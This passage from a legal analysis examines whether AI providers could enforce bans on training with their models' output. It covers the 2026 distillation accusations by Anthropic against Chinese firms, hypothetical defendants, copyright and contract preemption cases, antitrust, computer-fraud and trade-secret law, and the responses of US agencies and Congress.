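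Researchers can ask for permission. Meta invites academics to email it about prohibited uses and considers requests case by case. But getting permission takes time, and requiring it lets a company decide who may study its models. Willison's remark about Llama suggests that Llama's ban stopped less research than its wording implied. If so, the burden fell mostly on researchers who followed the license.

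## Disputes over training bans and whether courts would enforce them

As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have sued anyone for breaking a training ban, although Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly accused several companies of distillation. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) found that providers had suspended some accounts for breaching their terms but had never sought damages or an injunction (a court order to stop). Predictions about how a court would rule therefore rest on similar cases, mostly about scraping (the automated copying of websites).

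### The accusations of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models. It alleged that they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and over 150,000 (under 1%) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

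Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from technical records and, in some cases, from what other firms had observed. It did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check them. It accused the companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions, since it does not offer Claude commercially in China. It called distillation itself a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models.

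In a memorandum to the US House Select Committee on China earlier that month, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of trying to "free-ride" on US technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic slams Chinese AI firms for harvesting data from its Claude chatbot* (2026). OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reported.

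In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, telling US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026).

Alibaba had not responded to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic and said distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is, so his point does not answer the charge about false accounts. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear to have replied publicly to the February accusations.

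### Two possible defendants

Suppose two US companies each collect a million answers from Claude and train a rival coding assistant on them. The first has a paid account in its own name, and Anthropic has never warned it. The second lost its account for breaking the terms and came back under false names. Both have broken the training ban, but the second faces far more legal risk because several possible claims depend on how a company got the answers.

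| Anthropic's possible claim | Paying customer in good standing | Banned user under false names |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the answers | Weak | Weak |
| Breach of the training ban | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Breach of the rules on access | None | Strong |
| Computer fraud | Very weak | Strong, if Anthropic can prove enough loss |
| Trade secrets | Weak | Possible, but untested |

Neither company has much to fear from copyright, because Claude's answers probably have none under US law.

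Anthropic could instead argue that the answers derive from something it does own, such as its collection of training data. Henderson and Lemley doubt this would work. Copyright protects a collection only if its contents were selected creatively, and gathering whatever is available on the internet doesn't qualify. An answer also rarely resembles the collection closely enough to count as derived from it. The argument would also be awkward for a provider, because some writers suing AI companies argue that models derive from their books.

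### What Thomson Reuters v. Ross adds

In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross, a startup whose legal search engine competed with Westlaw, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. A contractor for Ross used thousands of headnotes to write questions for about 25,000 memos, each pairing a question with more and less relevant passages from opinions. Ross trained its search engine on the memos. The district court had found that Ross infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

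The Third Circuit agreed that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. It also held that Ross could not rely on fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a license, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* described the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

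Like the defendant in that case, a company that distills Claude to build a rival assistant copies a competitor's text to train a substitute. If Claude's answers were protected by copyright, the ruling would weaken the company's fair use defense. But people wrote the headnotes, and a defendant needs a fair use defense only if there is a copyright to infringe. The ruling therefore gives Anthropic no claim over text that Claude wrote.

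Providers may lose more from the ruling than they gain, because authors and publishers can cite it against them. Anthropic relied on fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where a judge accepted the defense for training on books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies. It is unclear how far the Ross ruling extends to chatbots, since Ross's product only returned passages from existing opinions. Lawyers expect early tests of this in pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

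Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways.

### Breach of contract and preemption

Both companies accepted Anthropic's terms, and US courts usually enforce online terms if users had reasonable notice of them. The companies' best defense against the training ban is preemption. The federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contracts are governed by state law. The companies would argue that Anthropic is using a contract to control the copying of text, which is a matter for copyright law.

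Federal appeals courts disagree about when this defense works. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a license that barred commercial use of telephone listings sold on CD-ROM, even though it assumed the listings were not copyrighted. It reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the people who agree to it, so the two are not equivalent. The ruling helps Anthropic because the court enforced standard terms that restricted the use of unprotected material.

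The Second Circuit took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, which runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching the site's terms by showing the transcriptions in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that the Copyright Act preempted its claim because Genius was trying to control copying.

Henderson and Lemley consider distillation "almost exactly the same scenario", since a provider also uses its terms to control text it does not own. But Google displayed the lyrics to the public, while a distiller can train on answers without publishing them. Anthropic could therefore argue that its ban restricts use, not copying. A distiller could reply that training on text requires copying it.

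Preemption can apply to material that copyright does not protect, such as the facts in a book, because companies could otherwise use contracts to recreate rights that Congress chose not to grant. Henderson and Lemley point out that no court has decided whether machine-written text falls within the scope of preemption. Anthropic could argue that it doesn't, because a text without a human author is not the kind of work the Copyright Act deals with. Henderson and Lemley expect this argument to fail, since facts have no human author either.

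*X v. Bright Data* (2024) is the most useful recent case for the two companies. Bright Data had collected public posts from X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and sold the data. X sued for breach of its terms, among other claims. Judge William Alsup, of a federal district court in California, asked whether X's claims would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, a test called conflict preemption. He gave three reasons why they would:

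- X's users had given it only a non-exclusive license to their posts, so it had no right to exclude others from copying them.
- The terms would have prevented people from copying posts in ways that fair use allows.
- X was trying to control material that Congress had left free for anyone to use, such as user names.

Henderson and Lemley think that similar reasons apply to AI providers, which give up their rights in output, rely on fair use themselves and restrict text that probably has no copyright. But Claude's answers differ from public posts because Anthropic generates each one on request for a customer who has accepted its terms, so it can argue that it is setting conditions for a service. Other courts don't have to follow Alsup, who also distinguished X's "massive regime of adhesive terms", which users could not negotiate, from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties. A large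 customer that negotiated its own agreement with Anthropic would find it harder to rely on his decision.

### Anthropic on the other side

Anthropic has itself argued for preemption. Reddit sued it in state court, alleging that it had scraped Reddit's website in breach of the user agreement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law preempted Reddit's claims. The federal court disagreed and sent the case back to state court in March 2026, according to *License to Distill*, an analysis by Variant, an investment firm that sees distillation as a check on the largest AI companies.

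The ruling does not necessarily conflict with *X v. Bright Data*. X complained about the copying and sale of posts, while Reddit's claim for unjust enrichment (a benefit gained unfairly at another's expense) also relied on allegations that Anthropic had bypassed safeguards and misrepresented what it was doing. And the federal court was deciding only which court should hear the case, so Anthropic may be able to raise preemption again in state court.

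As a defendant, Anthropic benefits if copyright law preempts terms like Reddit's. But if it sued a company for distilling Claude, it would need a court to find that copyright law does not preempt its own terms, so its loss to Reddit could help it in such a case. The March ruling does not stop Anthropic from taking both positions, but its opponents could cite its earlier arguments against it.

Henderson and Lemley see this conflict as one reason providers may avoid suing. Losing could strengthen the case law against training bans, and winning could make it easier for websites to enforce their own terms against AI companies. Henderson and Lemley offer the same explanation for why Google has not sued AI companies that reportedly scrape YouTube.

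### What Anthropic would have to prove

Even if the training ban survived a preemption defense, Anthropic would need to prove its loss to recover substantial damages. The first company paid the normal price for every answer. Anthropic might lose customers to the new coding assistant, but that loss would come from the use of the answers, which raises the preemption question again. X had the same problem. According to Variant, Alsup accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data but dismissed the contract claim because X had alleged harm only from the scraping and sale of data.

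Anthropic has a better contract claim against the second company. Anthropic's terms also require accurate account information and forbid users to bypass its protective measures. These rules concern honesty and access, so it is much harder to argue that they serve the same purpose as copyright. Anthropic would still have to show a loss caused by the access itself, such as the cost of investigating the false accounts.

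### Antitrust

The companies could also argue that the training ban breaks antitrust law. A US business can generally refuse to deal with a competitor. In 2020, for example, a court rejected hiQ Labs' antitrust claims against LinkedIn, which had tried to stop the data company from scraping public profiles. But courts are more suspicious of a business that deals with others only if they agree not to compete.

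In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), the plaintiffs alleged that LinkedIn gave companies that had signed such agreements better access to its APIs. A federal court in California refused to dismiss the complaint. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the decision shows only that the legal theory is plausible.

To win on this theory, a company would have to show that the ban harms competition across the market. That is difficult if the company could train on another model's output instead. OpenAI and Google have similar bans, which helps the company's case, but open-weight models such as Gemma 4 give it an alternative. Antitrust law would do little to excuse the second company's use of false names, because a rule against lying about one's identity does not restrict competition.

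### Claims about access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to search a license-plate database that he was allowed to use for his work. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to access the database even though he misused it. The first company is in a similar position because Anthropic let it use Claude, and breaking the terms does not make that access unauthorized under the Act.

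The second company no longer had permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company acted without authorization when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A company that returns under false names can hardly claim it thought it still had permission. Anthropic would still have to prove at least $5,000 in loss, and Variant notes that courts disagree about whether the cost of investigating an intrusion counts.

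The companies that Anthropic accused in 2026 may fall between these two examples. If Anthropic had never banned one of them, a court would have to decide whether Anthropic's regional restrictions and account checks made that company's access unauthorized. A restriction stated only in the terms would probably not be enough.

Trade secret law also treats the two companies differently. A model's weights and training methods can be trade secrets, but the law allows people to study a product they obtained fairly and work out how it was made. The first company can rely on this rule, although Anthropic's terms forbid reverse engineering and courts have often enforced such clauses. The second company has a weaker defense, because the federal statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a secret.

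The second company saw only Claude's answers, so Anthropic would still have to identify a secret that the company took. Anthropic could argue that a million answers together reveal the secrets behind the model. No court has accepted that argument, according to Variant.

### The turn to governments

Anthropic's strongest claims are against companies that used false accounts, but many of the companies it has accused are in China, where US court judgments are rarely enforceable. Its terms also do not bind a US business that builds on a Chinese open-weight model, even if the model's developer trained it on Claude's answers. These limits help explain why providers have taken their complaints to Congress. Anthropic has also argued that Chinese companies use distillation to offset the advantage that US export controls on advanced chips are meant to protect.

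In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusations in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, in breach of the providers' terms, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

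The agencies wrote in the advisory that DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This inconsistency does not refute the wider accusation, but it is a reason to treat the advisory's details with caution.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advised US AI companies to use defenses that do not depend on winning a lawsuit: detecting suspicious use, sharing information with one another and subtly altering their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm honest customers, because a provider that suspected the wrong company would sell it worse answers without telling it.

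In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on US companies' use of Chinese models. They had requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on capabilities extracted from US models. They also found that US companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best US models.

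One group of the committees' recommendations is titled "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", but these recommendations are not law. One of the accused companies, Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already subject to US export restrictions because the Commerce Department had added it to the Entity List in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic's accusations.

Variant expects US providers to lobby for a law barring US companies from using Chinese models. Such a law would apply to businesses that never accepted a provider's terms. It would also take cheap models away from companies that had no part in the distillation.
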